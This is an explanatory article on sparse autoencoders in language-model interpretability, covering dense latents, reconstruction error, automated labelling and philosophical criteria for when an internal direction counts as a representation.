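# Dense latents, position tracking and reconstruction error: do some features of language models represent nothing?

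## What do sparse autoencoders find, and what do they leave over?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces people can understand. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. The pieces are directions in the space of the larger network's activity, and there are often many thousands of them. Some have plain meanings, such as a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, that is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. Others have no obvious meaning, and some of the activity isn't captured by any direction. Researchers disagree about what these leftovers are.

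### Directions and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector, often with information from earlier tokens, and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still commonly used in research, an activation has 768 numbers.

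Those numbers seldom mean much individually. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the study that found the bridge direction, started from two hypotheses about where the meaning is instead. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that the concept is stronger the further an activation extends in that direction. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can have more of these directions than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold a great many more that are nearly at right angles. Measuring an activation along one of these directions picks up a little interference from the others, which stays small as long as few of them are in use at once.

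Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that superposition works only if each feature is active sparsely. A direction used on every other token would frequently interfere with its neighbours. A model can still have such directions, but the theory behind SAEs doesn't lead us to expect them.

A feature is a unit the model computes with. A latent is an entry in an SAE's dictionary, which may or may not match a feature. Many papers use "feature" for both, which assumes that latents match features, the point in question here.

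### How the autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of latent values $f(x)$, nearly all of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the few that remain:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each latent has one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, the direction that detects it, and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the direction it writes. The vectors $b$ are constant offsets. The function $\sigma$ decides which latents count as active. Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small:

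$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty $S$ on latent activity, with $\lambda$ setting how much accuracy the SAE should give up for sparsity. Neither term measures whether the latents are meaningful. Researchers hope that a sparse and accurate description will also be meaningful, but Sharkey and colleagues list sparsity's weakness as a proxy for interpretability among the method's known limitations.

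Early SAEs, including Anthropic's, used the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, and penalised the sum of the latent values. That penalty also shrinks latents that should be strongly active. Two later designs avoid this shrinkage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, used a TopK function, which keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and discards the rest, so the loss needs no penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used a JumpReLU function, which gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$, leaves values above $\theta$ unchanged and sets those below it to zero. Its penalty counts the active latents, regardless of their size. A TopK SAE therefore uses the same number of latents on every token, while a JumpReLU SAE can use more on some tokens than on others.

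A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose activations have three dimensions and the SAE has four latents, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, $d_3 = (0, 1, 0)$ and $d_4 = (0, 0, -1)$. To keep it simple, let the encoder read along the same directions the decoder writes, with no offsets and a JumpReLU threshold of 1.5 throughout. The activation $(3, 1, 2)$ then gives readings of 3, 2.2, 1 and −2. Only the first two clear the threshold, so the reconstruction is

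$$3\,(1, 0, 0) + 2.2\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3,\ 1.32,\ 1.76)$$

Subtracting the reconstruction from the original vector leaves the reconstruction error, $(0, -0.32, 0.24)$, whose squared length is 0.16. A plain ReLU would also have kept the third reading, and because $d_2$ and $d_3$ overlap, the second coordinate of the reconstruction would have been 2.32 instead of 1. The threshold is there to screen out this interference.

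Here is the same SAE on four tokens, whose mean activation is $(2, 1, 1)$:

| Token | Activation | Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | 1 and 2 | (3, 1.32, 1.76) | 0.16 | 2 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | (2, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 2) | 2 | (0, 0.96, 1.28) | 1.44 | 6 |
| 4 | (3, 2, 0) | 1 and 3 | (3, 2, 0) | 0 | 3 |

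On the second token, a real component of size 1 falls below the threshold and goes into the error. A TopK version with $k = 2$ would have kept latent 3 there and rebuilt the activation exactly.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the total error with the error of a lazy alternative, which is to guess the mean activation every time:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2} = \frac{2.60}{12} \approx 0.22$$

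L0 is the average number of latents active per token, here $(2 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.5$. Density is the share of tokens on which a given latent is active, here 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 for the four latents. Densities always add up to L0, so in a real SAE, a latent that fires on one token in three takes up as much of the L0 budget as about 3,300 latents that each fire on one token in ten thousand.

Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so the FVU was at most 0.35.

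Two experiments can use a latent's direction to test its effect on the model. Ablation removes the direction from the activation. For latent 1 on the first token above, that means subtracting $3\,d_1$ to leave $(0, 1, 2)$, then running the remaining layers to see how the predictions change. Steering adds to the activation along the direction. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge latent at ten times its highest natural value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both experiments give causal evidence, which reading examples cannot provide. However, they can also push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, so a large effect needs careful interpretation.

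### How a latent gets its label

An SAE doesn't label the directions it finds. The simplest way to label one is to collect the passages on which its latent fires most strongly and look for what they share. People can do this for a hundred latents, but SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), so language models now do most of the labelling.

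The pipeline of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, is representative. They ran an SAE over 10 million tokens of text and, for each latent, showed a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked. The model wrote a short description. A second model then received the description and had to predict where the latent fires. There are several ways to score that prediction:

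- In simulation, the scorer estimates the latent's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the true values.
- In detection, the scorer judges whether a whole passage activates the latent.
- In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places.

Paulo and colleagues prefer to treat a latent's label as a yes-or-no classifier because latents are sparse. A latent activates on less than 0.01% of the passages in the corpus, so most of what there is to know about it is whether it is on.

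A latent's label also depends on which examples it is based on. Labels based only on the strongest firings were specific but missed the weaker ones, while labels based on the full range of strengths were sometimes too vague to be useful. Recent protocols combine the two kinds of examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the range. It also tests each label on passages where the latent does not fire but a similar one does, which is a harder test than using random text.

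All this works well for a latent that fires on one token in ten thousand. Over 10 million tokens it fires about a thousand times, so 40 examples are a fair sample. Very little text is about suspension bridges, so if all 40 passages are, that is not a coincidence. Passages where the latent does not fire are easy to find, since only about one 32-token passage in 300 would include a token on which it fires.

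A latent that fires on one token in three fires more than 3 million times in the same text. The 40 strongest examples are only one firing in 80,000, all from the extreme end of its range. If the firings were spread at random, about two in a million 32-token passages would contain none. Real firings come in clumps, so silent passages are more common than that, but the detection test still has few of them to use. Anything the 40 passages share is probably shared by most text. An on-or-off description may also miss the information entirely if it is in how strongly the latent fires, as it would be for a quantity that rises steadily through a document.

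A good score would also be weak evidence that a label describes what a latent represents. Gao and colleagues scored labels by precision (how often the latent fires where the label predicts it) and recall (how many of the firings the label catches), and found that very dense latents were trivially easy to explain by these measures. The label "any token" has perfect recall for every latent because it predicts firing everywhere. Its precision is one in ten thousand for the sparse latent above and one in three for the dense one, although it is equally uninformative about both.

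The scores have problems even for sparse latents. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, rescored fuzzing tests on the public site Neuronpedia with a rule that ignores the label and only counts the marked tokens, given the number of marks on the false examples. The rule reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false examples) of 0.969, against 0.838 for the language models that had read the label. Chen shows that readers can learn little about a label from the level of its score, but does not show that published rankings are wrong. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that the choice of text, examples, labelling model and wording together changed scores more than the design of the SAE did. So a poor score for a dense latent is weak evidence about the latent.

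A latent can also be labelled by its effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one in Google's Gemma 2 9B model that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple pattern. Latents whose input-based explanations scored badly tended to be slightly easier to explain by their effects. *From Input to Output* (2026) scores a description on both what activates the latent and what the latent changes in the output. Some supposedly unlabelled latents may lack labels only because researchers looked for them in the inputs rather than the effects.

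### What resists a label

Dense latents are usually defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. In the SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, which have about 131,000 latents each, they never made up more than 0.06% of the total, or roughly 80 latents. But because each is active on more than 10% of tokens, 80 dense latents would account for at least 8 of the latents active on an average token (the L0). In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) describe dense latents as hard to interpret from their activation patterns alone, and ask whether they are a by-product of optimisation or represent signals that really are dense in the residual stream.

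Some directions seem to concern the model's own processing more than the text. A direction may track how far a token is from the start of the document or sentence, affect which earlier tokens the model attends to, or adjust the model's confidence, meaning how narrowly it concentrates its probability on a few next tokens. Many of these directions show up as dense latents, but they raise a different problem. They are hard to interpret partly because a 32-token excerpt does not show where in its document it came from, and a list of words does not show how confident the next prediction was. Plotting a latent against position may reveal a near-perfect match, but whether a direction that matches position represents it is still an open question.

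The reconstruction error is a different vector for every token, with no latents to label and no list of strongest examples. Some researchers call it the model's "dark matter". It could be noise, features too rare for the dictionary to have learned, or structure that no sum of a few directions can capture. Researchers have begun to split it into parts to find out.

There are three kinds of explanation for these leftovers. The first is that they come from the limits of the method. An SAE has to describe everything as a sparse sum of fixed directions. Where the model does not work that way, the SAE will produce latents that correspond to nothing in the model, and its reconstruction error will include parts that do correspond to something. If so, a different training method should remove many of the leftovers, as should a different kind of decomposition, such as a transcoder, which approximates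 a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations.

Another answer is that these latents are representations nobody has yet understood. Each direction represents something, but that thing may be abstract, graded, hard to express in human vocabulary, or visible only in the model's output. On this view, the labelling is at fault, and better labels will fix the problem one latent at a time.

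The remaining answer, and the most radical, is that some of these directions are real features that represent nothing. A computer program may multiply all its numbers by a constant to keep them within range. The program needs the constant, but the constant doesn't represent anything. A model might likewise have housekeeping directions, which it uses to run its own computation and which don't have to represent anything to be useful. Current practice has no category for them. Kim and colleagues sort badly labelled latents into those where the label missed a pattern and those where the SAE produced a bad latent. A housekeeping direction with no pattern in its examples would fall into the second group and be counted as an SAE error, even though the feature is real.

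Each answer may be right about some directions, but the usual experiments distinguish some of the answers better than others. Retraining the SAE can show that a latent is only a product of the training method, and ablation can show that the model computes some structure but never uses it. Neither experiment can distinguish a housekeeping direction from a representation nobody has deciphered, because both reappear after retraining and removing either one changes what the model does. Distinguishing them requires a test for when a direction counts as a representation at all.

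## When does a direction in a model count as a representation?

Some definitions of "feature" rule out a feature that represents nothing before anyone has run an experiment. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the Anthropic paper that inspired much of the work on SAEs, considered three:

- A feature is any function of the input.
- A feature is the presence in the input of a concept people can understand.
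- A feature is a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing.

All three definitions mention the input, but any direction in a language model satisfies the first. The model computes the same activations whenever it receives the same text, so the reading along any direction is a function of the input, even if that reading never changes. Elhage and colleagues thought this definition was too broad because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". They also doubted the second, since a network might discover structure that people don't yet understand. They wrote the paper with the third in mind, though they admitted it is slightly circular.

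The second and third definitions rule out features that represent nothing. Under the first, such features could exist, but only because everything counts as a feature. Whether they exist is a real question only if "feature" means a unit the model computes with, whether or not it represents anything. The examples that motivated Elhage and colleagues' paper already tend to fit this meaning. They wanted the word to cover "action" neurons, which help a model produce certain words and are identified by their effect on the output.

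Researchers use "feature" sometimes for the state inside the model and sometimes for what that state is about, which is another ambiguity in the word. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) credits Williams and colleagues with pointing this out. Philosophers call the state the vehicle and what it is about the content. On a street map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the streets is the content. In these terms, a housekeeping direction would be a vehicle with no content.

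### The job of a representation

"Representation" is just as loose a term. Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that in machine learning it often means any intermediate activation, and in that sense every direction is part of a representation. The philosopher William Ramsey encountered this loose usage as a graduate student in San Diego in the 1980s, when he asked researchers how the nodes of their neural networks functioned as representations. Often they shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?"

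In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) poses what he calls the job description challenge, which requires anyone who calls a physical state a representation to explain how it serves as one in the system that contains it. Working out what the state is about is a separate task. A theory of content might imply that a certain brain state is about flies, but we would still need to know how the brain uses that state and why it matters to that use that the state is about flies.

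Ramsey's main target is the idea that a state represents whatever reliably sets it off. He calls such states receptors, and he thinks most of them are only relays. *Representation Re-construed* recounts that, by the receptor standard, a gun's firing pin represents whether someone has pulled the trigger, and rusting iron represents the presence of water and oxygen. *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of Ramsey's book, adds that even an explanation of a mental ability without representations would presumably include inner states that respond to particular inputs. Those states would be representations by the receptor standard, so a non-representational explanation becomes almost inconceivable. Ramsey takes this as a sign that the standard is wrong, since the claim that minds use representations is supposed to be one that could turn out false.

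The states that meet Ramsey's challenge are parts of a model or simulation. For example, a program that plans a route by manipulating an internal map uses parts of the map to stand in for parts of the city. Ramsey finds such stand-ins in classical symbolic theories of the mind, but mostly not in theories based on neural networks.

*Representation Re-construed* agrees with Ramsey that the firing pin represents nothing, but questions whether cognitive scientists ever relied on so crude a notion. Ramsey's standard is also hard to apply to SAEs. Judged by its strongest examples alone, the Golden Gate Bridge latent is a receptor too, because it fires on text about the bridge. If receptors represent nothing, the bridge latent represents no more than the most puzzling dense latent does, and the standard doesn't pick out a special class of features. A useful standard has to count ordinary, well-labelled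 latents as representations while still ruling some features out.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a standard of roughly that strength. In Harding's summary, a component represents a property when it carries correlational information about that property and the information helps to explain how the system performs a "task function". A task function is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. One of Shea's examples, which Yetman borrows, is a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. A single explanation based on the squirrel's goal and its sense of where things are covers all these conditions, whereas a purely neural explanation would have to be different for each one.

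The task also provides a standard of correctness, because correct representations help to explain success and incorrect ones help to explain failure. For a language model, the obvious stabilising process is training. But Harding notes that models are trained in several stages with different objectives, and that people then use them for tasks that none of those stages trained them for. It may therefore be unclear which task a given direction serves, and what would count as an error.

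### Describing and directing

Most of these examples concern states that describe how things are, but a state can also be an instruction. Ruth Millikan gave a blueprint as an example, and argued in 1995 that some representations both describe and instruct. She called these pushmi-pullyu representations. A honeybee's dance, for instance, indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees to it. Latents that are easier to label by their effects than by their inputs might be instructions too.

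But affecting the output isn't enough to make a direction a representation. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, argues that philosophers have neglected the question of when a directive state is a representation, and that the answer should make us use the label more sparingly. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen around the body, but they aren't a command to distribute it. Similarly, a motoneuron in the spinal cord merely causes a muscle to contract when it fires. Ward calls such states triggers. They are the output-side counterpart of Ramsey's receptors.

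Ward puts two conditions on a directive representation. First, it must be able to bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. A state of the premotor cortex can represent grasping because it produces a grasp through different finger movements, depending on the object and the starting position. Second, its contribution must be specific, so that fine changes in the state make fine changes in the outcome. Throwing a ball requires certain states of the cerebellum that keep the body balanced, but these states don't represent "throw ball" because they contribute in the same general way to nearly everything the body does. They are about the closest example in the philosophical literature to a housekeeping direction.

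Some of the "action" neurons that Elhage and colleagues wanted to include may be triggers by Ward's standard. A neuron near the end of a model that only adds to the score of one word has just one way of producing that effect. A direction in an earlier layer might not be a trigger if later layers produced the same result by different routes depending on the context.

### Criteria for language models

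Harding's paper turns the philosophical ideas into conditions that researchers can test on a language model. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input, for a given task, if it meets three criteria:

- **Information.** The activations bear information about the property.
- **Use.** The model uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** An activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

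Harding describes them as building blocks for a theory of representation, and doesn't claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

For the first criterion, Harding uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $Z$ is the property, $h$ is the activation, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose $Z$ is whether a night is freezing, which is true of half of all nights, and $h$ is a frost light that is right 90% of the time, on freezing and non-freezing nights alike. The uncertainty about $Z$ is 1 bit before seeing the light and about 0.47 bits after, so the light carries about 0.53 bits of information. A light that is always on carries none. In practice, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. If it succeeds on examples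 it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about the property.

However, many things carry information that no system uses. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. It also stresses that high mutual information doesn't make a state a representation, because the operations downstream have to be sensitive to what the state is about.

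To test Harding's second criterion, a researcher would reduce the information about the property in the activation, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether performance falls. Leaving everything else unchanged is hard because the same activation carries information about many properties, so an attempt to erase one may damage others. Researchers also can't directly see how the later layers decode the property. Harding therefore uses a range of plausible probes as proxies and requires the intervention to reduce the information available to all of them. A fall in performance after ordinary ablation shows that the model depended on the direction, but not that it depended on the information about the property.

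Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One explanation is that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, the later layers are doing what they normally do with a verb, and the mistake is in the state they received. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) also argues that the possibility of error separates representation from mere information. It uses "information" to mean whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, so information is always true. If a frost warning light comes on during a warm night, an engineer can learn from it that the sensor is faulty, but the light is still wrong about the frost it is meant to indicate.

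Yetman's reply to Harding keeps the first two criteria in a modified form and drops the third. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent something: it carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The robustness condition addresses Yetman's objection that Harding's criteria tie a representation to one task at a time. A map of Toronto, for example, should help its owner get from any point in the city to any other.

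Yetman argues against the misrepresentation criterion with the example of a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map, while someone who reads an accurate map upside down will fail reliably. A map's accuracy therefore doesn't settle whether its user succeeds, and Yetman concludes that the test for representation needn't include the possibility of misrepresentation. The examples show that errors don't always cause failures, but they don't describe a representation that couldn't be wrong, and the first map is wrong about most of the city. Yetman's better example is knowledge, which represents the world but by definition can't be false. It is hard to see what in a single direction would correspond to knowledge.

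Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply the three criteria to a state in the middle of a computation. Their example is a small circuit that takes two pairs of items and outputs whether both pairs match or neither does. One internal variable records whether the first pair matches, a second does the same for the second pair, and the output compares the two. If the second pair is two smiling faces, the second variable should be 1. If an experimenter forces it to 0, the rest of the circuit computes as if the faces were different and gives the wrong answer. So the variable carries information about whether the faces match, the circuit uses that information, and the variable can misrepresent it. The variable's content comes from its place between the inputs and the output, provided those already have content.

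Geiger and colleagues also find a difficulty in deciding what counts as an error. A trained network might behave like this circuit except on one pair of different faces, which it treats as the same. It is natural to call that a misrepresentation, but a slightly more complicated description, with the exception written into it, would fit the network perfectly and contain no errors. Calling the network wrong therefore means preferring the simpler description even though it is less exact. Geiger and colleagues suggest reasons for doing so, for instance that simpler descriptions may predict better in new cases. Few people would hesitate over human concepts like "the same expression", but the choice may be far from obvious for an unfamiliar internal quantity.

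### The loop counter and the regress

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raised these problems for SAEs in a 2024 essay on what he called the strong feature hypothesis. He divides it into two claims, that a model's whole computation consists of operations on linear directions and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a big enough catalogue of latents would completely describe the model. Smith accepts that models represent many things as directions but doubts that they represent everything that way. He also points out that directions could be the parts a model computes with even if some have no single, understandable meaning.

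His example is a loop counter, the variable a program uses to track its progress when it repeats an operation a set number of times. The counter has a simple and definite role, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so understanding it requires understanding the loop. If language models have variables like this, the usual practice of labelling latents from the text that activates them will fail on some genuine features.

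The example is a strong objection to the practice, but a poor example of a feature that represents nothing. Suppose a program starts with 3 and doubles it five times, using a counter to keep track, and gets 96. At any given step the counter has the same value whatever the starting number, so it carries no information about the input. It does carry information about how many doublings the program has done, which is why the program uses it. It can also be wrong. If a glitch adds an extra 1 after the second doubling, the counter reaches 5 after only four doublings, and the program stops at 48. The natural explanation is that the counter was wrong about the number of doublings. So the counter represents the progress of the computation, even though it carries no information about the input.

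Smith's other main argument is a regress, taken from Daniel Dennett's essay "Styles of Mental Representation". Suppose someone chooses a chess move by consulting a mental picture of the board. The picture helps, but something still has to choose a move on the pictured board, which is more or less the original problem. If every step required consulting another representation, the process would never end, so at some point the system must be built to do the right thing without consulting one. Dennett calls this tacit representation, in which a system behaves in accordance with a rule that no part of it explicitly encodes. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess partly by searching through possible continuations. It may prefer one move to another because of the outcome of a long search, without any internal variable that encodes the reason.

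The same argument applies to a latent for Arabic text. If a model recognises Arabic by activating an Arabic feature, we still have to explain how that feature recognises Arabic. In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that this regress was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis that give each direction a single meaning, and that he should have said outright that the hypothesis was wrong. He still found the more modest version more defensible, though he remained sceptical of it. In that version, directions are the model's internal format but may not be interpretable. On his view, representations get their meaning from what the model does with them.

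The regress shows that representations can't explain everything a model does, because something has to act on them without using further representations. That something could be the weights, the fixed numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. If the weights do all the non-representational work, every direction in the model's activations could still have content, so the regress leaves open whether any direction lacks it.

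Tacit representation doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns content that a system has without any direction carrying it. A housekeeping direction would be a direction with no content. Ramsey objects to treating a structure as a representation of a skill just because it helps to produce the skill, since the term would then apply to every working part. The cerebellar states that keep a thrower upright belong to a system that knows how to throw, but this doesn't make them about throwing. The same objection applies to the argument that a housekeeping direction represents some of a system's tacit knowledge of how to write English because it belongs to that system.

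### Four tests

These accounts disagree, but they have enough in common to support four tests. None of these authors proposes this combination of tests or the sorting of directions that follows from it.

1. **The direction carries information.** Its value goes with something else, which may be in the text, in the model's own computation or in the output that follows.
2. **The model uses it.** Changing the direction changes what the model does.
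3. **The model uses it because of that information.** Breaking the link between the direction and what it carries information about makes the model do worse, even if the values stay within their normal range.
4. **It can be wrong.** There are circumstances in which its value would be false or, if it is directive, in which the model would fail to bring about what it specifies.

Harding's criterion of use covers both the second and third tests. They are worth separating because ablation, the most common experiment, mainly provides evidence about the second.

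A digital thermostat can show how the tests work. Its program averages ten readings from a sensor to estimate the room's temperature, compares the estimate with the owner's target, and switches the boiler on or off.

The temperature estimate is a descriptive representation. It carries information about the room, and the program relies on it for that reason. When the sun shines on the sensor, the estimate may be 25 degrees in a 19-degree room. The boiler then stays off, which would be the right response if the room were warm.

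The target is a directive representation. Setting it to 20 degrees may make the boiler run for ten minutes on a mild evening and two hours on a cold one, so it brings about one outcome through different behaviours, as Ward requires. Changing the target by one degree changes the room's temperature by about a degree. If someone leaves a window open and the room never gets above 17, the system has failed to meet the target, but the target isn't false.

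A scaling constant is the simplest housekeeping variable. If the chip can only store whole numbers, the program can multiply all temperatures by 10, so that 19.5 degrees becomes 195. The program needs a factor like this to keep the fractions, but 20 or 50 would work just as well if used throughout. Because the factor never varies, it carries no information and cannot misrepresent anything.

A housekeeping variable can change value. Suppose the program also waits a few seconds before switching on the boiler, so that the houses on a street don't all draw power at once. It sets the delay from the last digit of the latest sensor reading, to make it irregular. The delay carries information about the temperature, and removing it would cause surges, so it passes the first two tests. It fails the third because the program doesn't use the delay as a guide to the temperature, and an irregular delay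 from any other source would work equally well. Similarly, the value of a direction in a language model, such as one that tracks position, could in principle match something in the text perfectly for reasons that have nothing to do with how the model uses it.

By-products fail an earlier test because nothing uses the information they carry. To calculate the average, the program first adds up the ten readings. If the sum then stays in memory and nothing reads it again, it carries the same information as the average but has no further effect. A probe would still recover the average from it, just as a forester can tell a tree's age from its rings. Some researchers argue that activations contain much unused structure like this.

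A method artefact is a product of the analysis method, not a variable in the program. Suppose an engineer who can't see the source code uses a statistical tool to split the chip's memory into components, and one component is a mixture of the temperature and the target, as in the "cat plus car" problem. The mixture carries information, and interfering with it changes what the boiler does, because the same is true of both its ingredients. It might even appear to pass all four tests. Researchers therefore have to establish that a latent matches a unit in the model before the tests can show anything about that unit.

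| Kind | Carries information | Used | Used because of the information | Can be wrong | Thermostat example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive representation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by being false | Temperature estimate |
| Directive representation | Yes, about the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes, by going unfulfilled | Target |
| Housekeeping direction | Sometimes | Yes | No | No | Scaling factor, delay |
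| By-product | Usually | No | No | No | Leftover sum |
| Method artefact | Tests don't apply | Tests don't apply | Tests don't apply | Tests don't apply | Mixed component |

The third test can distinguish a housekeeping direction from a representation nobody has deciphered, even if researchers don't know what the direction might be about. They swap its value with the value from another occasion rather than removing it. This keeps the values in their usual range but breaks their connection to the circumstances. Swapping the thermostat's delays between nights would do no harm, but swapping its temperature estimates would leave the house too cold on some nights and too hot on others. The fourth test is more demanding because researchers need at least a guess at a state's content to say what would make it wrong. Failure to think of an error is therefore weak evidence that a direction has no content.

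Some states are still hard to classify. The signal that switches on the boiler does so in one fixed way, which makes it a trigger by Ward's standard and a relay by Ramsey's. Harding's criteria are looser. The signal carries information about whether the room needs heat, and if interference sets it off on a warm day, the boiler responds as though the room were cold. Even the firing pin passes the four tests if they are read loosely, because a dropped gun can go off as if someone had pulled the trigger. A stricter third test would exclude these cases by requiring the system to use the same state in different ways as circumstances change. But many ordinary latents might then fail too, since researchers have rarely shown that a model uses them so flexibly. So a direction that counts as housekeeping only under the stricter test can't be evidence for a special class of directions.

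The scaling factor illustrates a difficulty that is likely to arise in language models. Suppose the program used a factor of 100 for small numbers and 10 for large ones, and noted which it had used for each. Swapping the notes would make the program divide by the wrong factor and give wrong results. One could say that a note represents how the program stored the number next to it, just as the loop counter represents the number of doublings, or that it is one half of a mechanism that works only when the halves match. Directions that adjust a model's confidence raise the same problem. If a swap does no harm, that is good evidence of housekeeping on the occasions tested. If it does harm, researchers still have to find out what the value needs to match.

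## Are dense latents produced by the training method or by the model?

A latent that matches nothing in the model can't represent anything for the model, however often it fires. Researchers have tested whether dense latents are like this by changing either the SAE's training or the model's activations while keeping the other fixed. The results seem to conflict. A small change to the loss makes most dense latents disappear, which suggests that the training method creates them. Removing a small part of the activations has the same effect, which suggests that the latents come from the model.

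### Dense latents depend on the loss

Some evidence that dense latents are an artefact of training comes from 2024, when Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained three types of SAE on Gemma 2 9B and measured how often each latent fired over about 10 million tokens. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents above 10% density than Gated SAEs, an earlier type that computes two values for each latent, one to decide whether it is active and one to decide how strongly. When the two values are computed with shared weights, a Gated SAE computes the same kind of function as a JumpReLU SAE. However, the Gated training loss penalises the size of the values, while the JumpReLU loss penalises only the number of active latents. So the number of dense latents found in the same activations depends on what the loss penalises.

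The dense latents also tended to be less interpretable than the rest. They nearly vanished in the sparsest SAEs, though those SAEs were also the least accurate.

But the result depends on the threshold for "frequent". If it means firing on more than 1% of tokens, Gated SAEs have about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and sometimes considerably more. Among SAEs with an L0 of about 70, the TopK and JumpReLU ones had a small, separate group of very frequent latents. The Gated one had no such group, but its distribution of firing frequencies had a bulge between 1% and 10% that the others lacked. The Gated loss may prevent dense latents from forming, or it may spread the same content over several latents that each fire less often.

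### A penalty on frequency

Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a change to the JumpReLU loss could get rid of dense latents. In a 2025 post from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried one. They first explained why the usual L0 penalty permits dense latents. Averaged over many tokens, that penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the density of latent $i$. Since densities add up to L0, only their total matters. If one dense latent does more to reduce the reconstruction error than many rare ones with the same total density, training will favour it. TopK SAEs fix the total in advance and are just as indifferent to how the latents share it.

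Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the density. Up to constants, their penalty has the form

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the density at which the new term equals the old one. Well below $p_0$, a latent costs about what it did before. Well above it, the cost rises steeply. They kept the original term because a purely squared penalty would push all latents towards the same density. With $p_0 = 0.1$, and leaving out $\lambda$, the costs of three ways to spend the same L0 are:

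| Latents | L0 penalty | Penalty with the squared term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 latent with density 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 latents with density 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 30 latents with density 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty suppressed the dense latents and barely changed the spread of densities among the others. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with an ordinary JumpReLU SAE but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs. This suggests that an SAE without dense latents can do much better than a Gated SAE, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues had raised the possibility that it couldn't.

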